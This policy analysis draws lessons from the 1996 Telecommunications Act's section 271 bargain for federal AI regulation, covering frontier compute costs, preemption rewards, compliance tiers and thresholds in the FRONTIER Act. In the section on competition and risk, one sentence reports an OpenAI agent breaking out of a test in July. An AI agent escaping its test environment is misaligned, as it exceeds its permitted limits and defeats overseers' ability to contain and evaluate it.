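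*Quantifying the benefits of entry into local phone service* (Economides, Seim and Viard, 2008) estimates modest gains from local competition, based on the bills and choices of New York households from 1999 to 2003. Although competitors' share of residential lines grew from 6 percent to 22 percent by 2002, the average household gained the equivalent of only 83 cents a month, or 2.5 percent of its bill. Customers who switched gained $2.33. Most of the benefit came from new kinds of plan, such as a flat rate for local calls in New York City, and from non-price differences between the companies. State regulators still controlled the Bell's local prices, which left less room for competition to lower them.

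### How the conditions shrank

Competitors depended heavily on the Bells' networks. At the end of 2003 they leased 61 percent of their lines from established companies and resold another 16 percent, according to Economides and colleagues. The Bells' duty to lease parts of their networks at cost-based rates had been legally vulnerable from the start. The Supreme Court threw out the FCC's first list of those parts in January 1999. Bell Atlantic applied to offer long distance in New York before a new list was in force, and agreed to be judged by the old one.

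In January 2004 the Supreme Court removed one of the safeguards the FCC had relied on. A New York customer of AT&T had brought an antitrust suit over the lost orders, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* the Court held that failing to share a network as the 1996 act required did not by itself violate antitrust law. In March a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's revised leasing rules. The largest competitors stopped taking new local customers, and in early 2005 the FCC ended the duty to lease switching at cost-based rates, with a one-year transition for existing customers. Together, AT&T and MCI had served 85 percent of competitors' residential lines in New York.

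SBC bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon bought MCI in early 2006. By the end of that year, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three.

The checklist stayed in the statute. One item requires access to network elements at cost-based rates, but others list local lines, transport and switching without mentioning that pricing rule. The FCC read these other items as separate duties that survived the court's decision, but only at "just and reasonable" prices, which could be much higher than cost-based rates. The 1996 act also let the agency waive section 271 once companies had fully implemented it. In October 2004 the FCC decided that approval in every state met that test, and it stopped using the section to make the Bells share new fiber lines.

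The arrangement got the Bells to open their networks, although slowly. It did not produce lasting competition, and later decisions were much of the reason, because competitors in New York were still gaining customers when the courts and the FCC withdrew the terms they depended on. But companies that lease most of their lines are exposed to any change in the rules, and Congress had also left the central rule vague enough to invite years of lawsuits. Mobile phones, cable companies and internet calling were about to end long distance as a separate business, so AT&T and MCI might have sold themselves anyway.

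The statute let the FCC revoke an approval only if the company "ceased to meet" the conditions. When the conditions shrank, the Bells still met them and kept their approvals. A drafter who makes relief depend on a duty could provide that the relief ends or comes up for review if a court or an agency weakens the duty.

### Two reassessments in 2026

The act's thirtieth anniversary prompted new studies from think tanks on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI. The American Enterprise Institute held a panel in February 2026 and published the papers in July. In the introduction to *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, Jamison (2026) reports that the contributors agreed that the old system could not have lasted, that technology quickly overtook the act's legal categories, and that the best results came where policy left room for experiment. Jamison and Reed Hundt, who chaired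 the FCC when the act became law, also agree that the "grand bargain" between the Bells and the long-distance companies did not work out as planned.

They disagree about why and what to do next. Jamison argues that the act succeeded where it removed legal barriers and failed where regulators tried to manage competition through detailed sharing rules, which brought years of litigation. Adam Thierer, who supports preempting state AI laws, largely agrees, and both warn against building a similar system for AI. Hundt defends the sharing and pricing rules as necessary and proposes a federal AI commission. The economist John Mayo is more cautious about cause and effect. Prices fell and companies invested more than $2 trillion after 1996, but the internet and mobile phones arrived at the same time.

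Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) emphasizes market concentration. It argues that "scale won" and the old AT&T largely reassembled itself, and concludes that competition policy needs constant enforcement. It agrees with Jamison that lawmakers should not write rules around particular technologies, but it calls for an expert agency to monitor how dominant companies behave. For AI, it would first require access on fair terms to essential inputs, such as computing power and models, and then add safety audits and other oversight.

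New York's experience fits neither account well. Jamison writes that the sharing rules did little to encourage competition, yet competitors more than tripled their share of residential lines there while the rules lasted. Brookings treats open access as the foundation for everything else, but keeping access open in New York took years of work by a state commission, a $269 million penalty plan and an emergency settlement, and the average household gained less than a dollar a month in local service. Neither assessment considers section 271's incentive separately from the sharing rules it helped to enforce. The comparison with GTE suggests that the incentive was more successful than the rules.

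## Whether AI's market suits a staged transition

The bargain in section 271 depended on each Bell company owning the line into most homes in its territory and wanting to sell long distance, which the law forbade. The FCC could therefore let a Bell sell long distance in exchange for opening its local network to competitors. AI companies have little in common with the Bells, or with one another. A leading developer spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, while two people can build a product on somebody else's model within days. A transition that suits one of these businesses may not help the other.

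### What it costs to train a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A data center that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

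Established labs can raise money for large compute projects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest labs plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. But it concludes from Anthropic's case that financing probably won't be the first limit on their growth. A newcomer doesn't have an established lab's revenue to show lenders.

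A newcomer with enough money would still need chips. Epoch AI counts five labs at the computing frontier in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI chips are probably used elsewhere, so a newcomer could in principle rent capacity from a cloud company. But capacity is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year and still not buy enough to meet demand.

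Staff cost less than chips but are harder to find. Epoch AI once estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a leading model, hardware 47 to 67 percent, and energy the rest. Spending on chips has since grown so fast that staff's share has probably fallen. Few people have run a training project of this size, and the incumbents can outbid almost anyone for them. In May, Epoch put revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI.

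Data is the lowest of the four barriers. Anyone can collect public web pages, and publishers sell access to the rest. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is more than $50 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget. But a newcomer would have more trouble buying records of how hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot.

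Companies that follow the leaders pay less than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest went to experiments. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can skip many of them.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why very few companies might still end up making frontier models. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and almost nothing to serve to one more customer. A company with a billion customers can recover the development cost by charging each of them $10, while a rival with 100 million customers has to charge $100. The larger company can therefore charge less, win more customers and pay for the next model. Korinek and Vipra worry that one firm could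 come to dominate the market, and that companies that also own clouds or popular apps could shut out competitors. So far no firm dominates, partly because a new model loses its lead within months and every lab then has to pay to develop another.

### Open-weight models and products built on them

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. The Chinese lab Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in late October.

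The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Models small enough for a home computer trail by more. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the gap at a year or less for the best models that run on a consumer graphics card.

Producing an open-weight model still takes a lot of money. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, and they have trouble getting chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Users of an open-weight model, by contrast, pay only for the computers to run it.

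Companies that build on other companies' models face the lowest barrier to entry, and it keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games since 2023. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Across the five tests, the cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a startup paying $1 million a year for answers of a certain quality would pay about $77,000 for them a year later. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 after two years.

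The decline slows over time, which the average doesn't show. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article on the study, reports that the cost falls 66 percent a quarter when models first reach a given score and 32 percent a quarter two years later, which is still almost a fivefold fall each year. Developers may also train models for the tests, and real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every week. Total bills may not fall either, since Axios found that use of AI was growing faster than its price was dropping.

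Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own closed models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

Brookings sees a different danger for companies that build products. It expects model owners to move into applications as competition reduces profits on models, much as AT&T moved into local service when long distance became a cheap commodity. An owner could then favor its own product over a startup's, or bundle it with email and office software. Telecom regulators knew this kind of barrier well, and neither a state nor a federal safety law would remove it.

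### The telephone bargain applied to AI

The FCC could offer the Bells entry to a market that a statute had closed to them. No statute keeps an AI developer out of a market, so Congress would have to create a reward. The obvious one is release from state law, but that isn't worth much to frontier developers. If the three state acts together cost a developer $2 million a year, a year's release would save Anthropic what it now spends on computing in about 26 minutes.

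Congress could increase the reward by also releasing companies from chatbot laws, discrimination laws or injury suits, but the public would lose those protections. Long-distance bills appear to have fallen where a Bell company entered the market, so the reward in telecoms helped customers. Releasing companies from a safety law has no such benefit, apart from whatever they save on paperwork.

A license like the one in the MONITOR Act would give a regulator more bargaining power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a broader plan, not yet a bill, under which every AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress every ten years. Revoking a charter would shut down a working business, so companies could doubt that Congress would do it. Refusing to license the next model is a more believable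 threat because customers could keep using the current one.

The Bells also owned wires that competitors needed, and the law required the companies to share them. Brookings identifies chips, cloud computing, models and applications as possible chokepoints in AI, but different companies control each, and the frontier laws require information from developers without requiring anyone to share anything with a rival. Brookings argues that fair access has to come before safety oversight, because regulators can't audit systems that they can't see, test or access. But access for auditors is separate from access for competitors. A developer can let an auditor read everything, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest companies, without selling any service to a competitor.

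Whether anyone can measure compliance depends on the duty. New York tracked 152 measures of Bell Atlantic's service each month, and a lost order was easy to count. An official can check just as easily whether a developer published its framework, hired an auditor or reported an incident within 72 hours. The July bill's test for licensed auditors, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, is much vaguer, and nobody has a numerical measure for it. Required test scores would be more precise, but companies would train models to pass the tests. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

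After approval, the FCC's most useful sanction was the threat to stop Bell Atlantic from signing up new long-distance customers. Bringing back state law for a developer that broke its promises would be an easy but weak sanction, for the same reason that release from state law is a small reward. The July bill's fines of up to $1 million a day come to at most $365 million a year, about 1 percent of Anthropic's current computing bill. Its emergency orders are strong enough, but they require an imminent catastrophic risk. A drafter seeking a middle option could bar a company from releasing new models while an audit is overdue. Even an emergency order would not work on an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

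The speed of change in AI is the feature of its market that least suits a staged transition. New York's review of Bell Atlantic took about two and a half years, and the company's network was much the same at the end. If current trends held for that long, the cost of a given AI capability would fall about 600-fold and Anthropic's computing budget would grow 32-fold. Any approval based on the model a company had at the start would be obsolete by the time it arrived. The July bill's assessments, which recur at least every six months and examine a company's practices as well as its models, suit the industry better than a one-time review.

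These objections apply to relief that companies must earn, not to the duty-by-duty trigger, which ends each state duty when its federal replacement starts. The trigger doesn't rely on rewarding companies, and it works regardless of how many companies are in the industry.

### When more competitors mean more risk

Telecom regulators wanted more competitors because their problem was a monopoly's power over its customers. AI safety rules mainly protect people who never bought the product. Each additional company that trains a frontier model adds weights that somebody could steal and agents that could break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July. Competition may also lead companies to rush their safety testing.

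Concentration has dangers too. Brookings, like Korinek and Vipra, worries that if one or two companies controlled the most capable models, they would have enormous economic and political power. Customers and governments would also have no alternative if a company behaved badly, and fewer outside experts could check its claims. It's not clear how many frontier developers would be best for safety, so a law shouldn't assume that either more or fewer would be better.

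Legislators should therefore avoid market-share tests like the one Texas used for electricity. There, competitors' gains showed that customers no longer needed the old protection. An AI law that relaxed safety duties once newcomers had 40 percent of the market would do so just as the number of companies to oversee was rising.

A new company that only builds on existing models adds much less catastrophic risk, because those models are already on the market. It can still hurt people in ordinary ways, such as by offering a bad therapy chatbot, and state laws on particular uses deal with those harms.

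### Rewards that legislators have proposed

In March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from the 781 state AI bills then pending and offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government in return, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Other proposals offer protection from lawsuits or a temporary waiver of particular rules, often called a sandbox.

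| Proposal | What the company does | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Shares data with the federal government voluntarily | Relief from state AI laws | Congress has not adopted it |
| RISE Act, Sen. Cynthia Lummis, June 2025 | Publishes a model card and the model's design specification, and explains its limits to professionals | Immunity from suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product for a client | Not law |
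| California SB 813, 2025 | Gets certified by a private body that the state has approved | A defense in suits over injury or property damage | Did not pass the Senate in 2025 |
| SANDBOX Act, Sen. Ted Cruz, September 2025 | Applies with a list of risks and safeguards | Waiver of federal rules for two years, renewable up to ten in all | Not law |
| Texas sandbox | Applies to a state agency and reports every quarter | Up to 36 months without enforcement of the waived state rules | In force since January 2026 |
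| Utah AI office | Signs an agreement that limits the product's use | A year of lighter penalties or time to fix violations, with one extension | In force since May 2024 |

Large developers would probably value protection from lawsuits more than any other reward, since one verdict could cost more than years of safety reports. It also takes the most from the public. Under the RISE Act, an injured patient could still sue the doctor, who is supposed to check the AI's work, and the immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct by the developer. SB 813's original text would have protected developers even when the injured person had no professional to sue. A stranger hurt by a certified system could have lost the case against its developer even if the certifier had been careless.

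The value of a safe harbor also depends on how likely companies are to lose in court without it. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product under liability law, so companies don't know what the protection is worth. The protection matters less in a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn takes the opposite approach, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). It would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, but let federal and state attorneys general and private citizens sue AI developers over defective designs.

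Cruz's SANDBOX Act would do little for a frontier developer today, because it covers federal rules and the laws that require safety frameworks are state laws. But if Congress passed it alongside the FRONTIER Act, a developer might ask for a waiver of the federal rules that had replaced state law. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to either act.

Utah has the closest equivalent to section 271. In January 2026 it let Doctronic, a health startup, use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. State law had kept the company out of that business, so the permission was a real reward. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which gives the state results to measure, and the state can end the pilot if they are bad. Staged relief like this works for a company that deploys AI in a regulated profession, but a frontier developer faces no comparable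 barrier that a state could lift.

Kevin Frazier, who supports preemption, includes a model bill in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025). The bill would bar states for three years from regulating AI development, but a state could apply for a waiver to keep or adopt a particular rule. The state would have to show, among other things, that its rule did not burden other states. Since developers sell the same model everywhere, California would have trouble meeting that test for any rule on training. Every waiver would expire with the ban.

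Developers have also agreed to voluntary outside safety audits in the accord they signed with President Trump in September, according to AP. If companies accept audits without preemption, Congress has less reason to offer preemption in exchange for them. It still has reason to require audits, since a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

### Compliance costs by company size

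Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with a safety law costs every company $2 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $10 million. Financial regulation has produced a similar disparity. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that after Congress tightened audit rules, the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

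Congress later exempted the smallest companies from part of those rules, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same approach. Companies in its lowest tier must file only incident reports and a report on each new model. The table assumes that these reports account for $200,000 of the $2 million, and that the rest comes from the framework, audit and registration, which start at the large tier. All four companies are made up.

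| Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Tier in the July bill | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Very large | $2 million, plus licensed assessments | 0.04%, plus assessments |
| $20 million | $400 million | Large | $2 million | 10% |
| $10 million | $400 million | Frontier developer only | $200,000 | 2% |
| $10 million | Builds on another company's model | None | Nothing | 0% |

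The tiers cut the cost for the frontier developer earning $10 million from 20 percent of its revenue to 2 percent. They help the one earning $20 million less, because the federal bill's revenue threshold is $50 million over 36 months, an average of less than $17 million a year. The state acts set theirs at $500 million in a single year, so the bill can require a framework and audit from a company with about a thirtieth of the revenue that would trigger the same duties in Illinois.

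Revenue is a misleading measure for a company like that, however, because a large developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the 36 months, or about $333 million a year. $2 million is 0.6 percent of that annual spending, so the company can pay for an audit whatever its sales are. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, complained that the June draft's revenue test let a rich lab with no sales train frontier models and owe nothing. The July bill's spending test only partly fixes that, because a company must also meet a revenue test.

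The U.S. House text sets the same $1 million maximum daily fine for every frontier developer, whereas the three state acts reserve their main fines for large developers. Under the House text, a company earning $10 million a year could be fined its entire annual revenue for publishing a model report ten days late. A court could set a lower amount, but a startup's investors will look at the maximum. Congress could cap the daily fine at a percentage of revenue or AI spending, whichever is higher.

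Fees have the same weakness. The bill requires Commerce to collect enough from large developers to cover the cost of running the registry, but doesn't specify how to divide that cost among them. Equal shares would be simple but would cost the smallest of these developers the most relative to its size.

### Crossing a threshold during the transition

The July bill uses a company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. A company that becomes a large developer has 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor, or until one year after enactment if that is later. If the bill were enacted on March 1, 2027, a company that qualified that September would have until March 1, 2028. One that qualified on June 1, 2028, would have until August 30.

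Ninety days is short for a company that has never written a framework, but the company can easily foresee this kind of growth because it knows what it has spent. Finding an auditor may be harder. If only a few firms can do the work, the biggest developers will have booked them first, and the bill doesn't give newcomers more time.

A company moving from state to federal duties can go through a period when neither apply. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over the past 36 months is large under California's act but not under the July bill. If the preemption clause covers existing state laws, the company's duty to follow a published framework ends on March 1, 2027. If its 36-month spending then rises by $20 million each month, it reaches $1 billion on January 1, 2028, and the company must publish a federal framework by March 31, 2028. It will have had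 no framework duty for 396 days, a month longer than companies that were large under the bill from the start. If its spending leveled off at $900 million, the federal duty would never begin.

The duty-by-duty trigger solves this if drafters apply it to each company separately. California's rule would then bind this company until its own federal duty began. Under a simpler version, state law would end for everyone when the first federal duties took effect, and neither rule would cover this company until its own federal duty began.

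A lab may also fall back below $1 billion when its spending on one huge training run passes out of the 36-month window. The bill gives the 90-day grace period to a company that "first qualifies", so a lab that crossed the line a second time might have to meet every requirement immediately. Drafters could fix this by keeping a company in its tier for a year after it falls below the line.

The definition of an affiliate needs work too. The thresholds count a developer "together with its affiliates", so that a rich parent company can't avoid them by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. But the July text defines affiliates as companies that control, or are controlled by, one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix this.

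Thresholds can change how companies behave. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that American companies near the size limit for the audit exemption tended to invest less and pay out more cash, apparently to stay small. An AI lab is unlikely to hold back a billion-dollar training program to avoid a $2 million cost. A lab close to the very large tier might be more hesitant to enter it, since nobody yet knows what licensed assessments will cost.

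### Whether federal rules protect the incumbents

Frazier argues that early rules can entrench the companies best able to comply with them. New firms then enter the market late or not at all, and incumbents without challengers have little reason to pursue technology that would disrupt their own business. According to National Law Review, large technology companies often support some regulation, including licensing for powerful tools, while startups generally want lighter rules because they fear compliance costs could bankrupt them.

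Executives at big AI companies who support regulation also warn that their technology could be catastrophic, so their support doesn't prove that they want to keep competitors out. Whatever their motives, a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden on smaller companies.

The sponsors' answer is the tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five companies in the top tier, about as many as Hendrix expected the June draft's $500 million threshold to cover. A startup that builds on another company's model has no obligations. An audit is a trivial barrier to training a frontier model compared with a $38 billion data center, so paperwork isn't what keeps the number of frontier developers small.

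Even with the tiers, the rules could favor incumbents. The July bill requires each company to explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, and in a young field those are the practices of the first five or so companies. A newcomer with a cheaper or safer method might have to explain why it doesn't follow OpenAI's practices. Commerce could reduce this risk by letting a company show that a different method meets the same goal.

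Licensing is the bigger worry because under the MONITOR Act a developer would have to wait for federal approval before releasing a model. An incumbent could keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a newcomer with only one model would have nothing to sell. If Congress chooses licensing, it could set a deadline for decisions, as it did when it gave the FCC 90 days to rule on each Bell application.

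The tiers also weaken the argument that preemption would help small businesses. The rules that affect most of these businesses cover chatbots, hiring tools and medical uses, and the FRONTIER Act leaves those to the states. A startup selling a hiring tool in all fifty states would have to follow the same rules after the bill passed as before.
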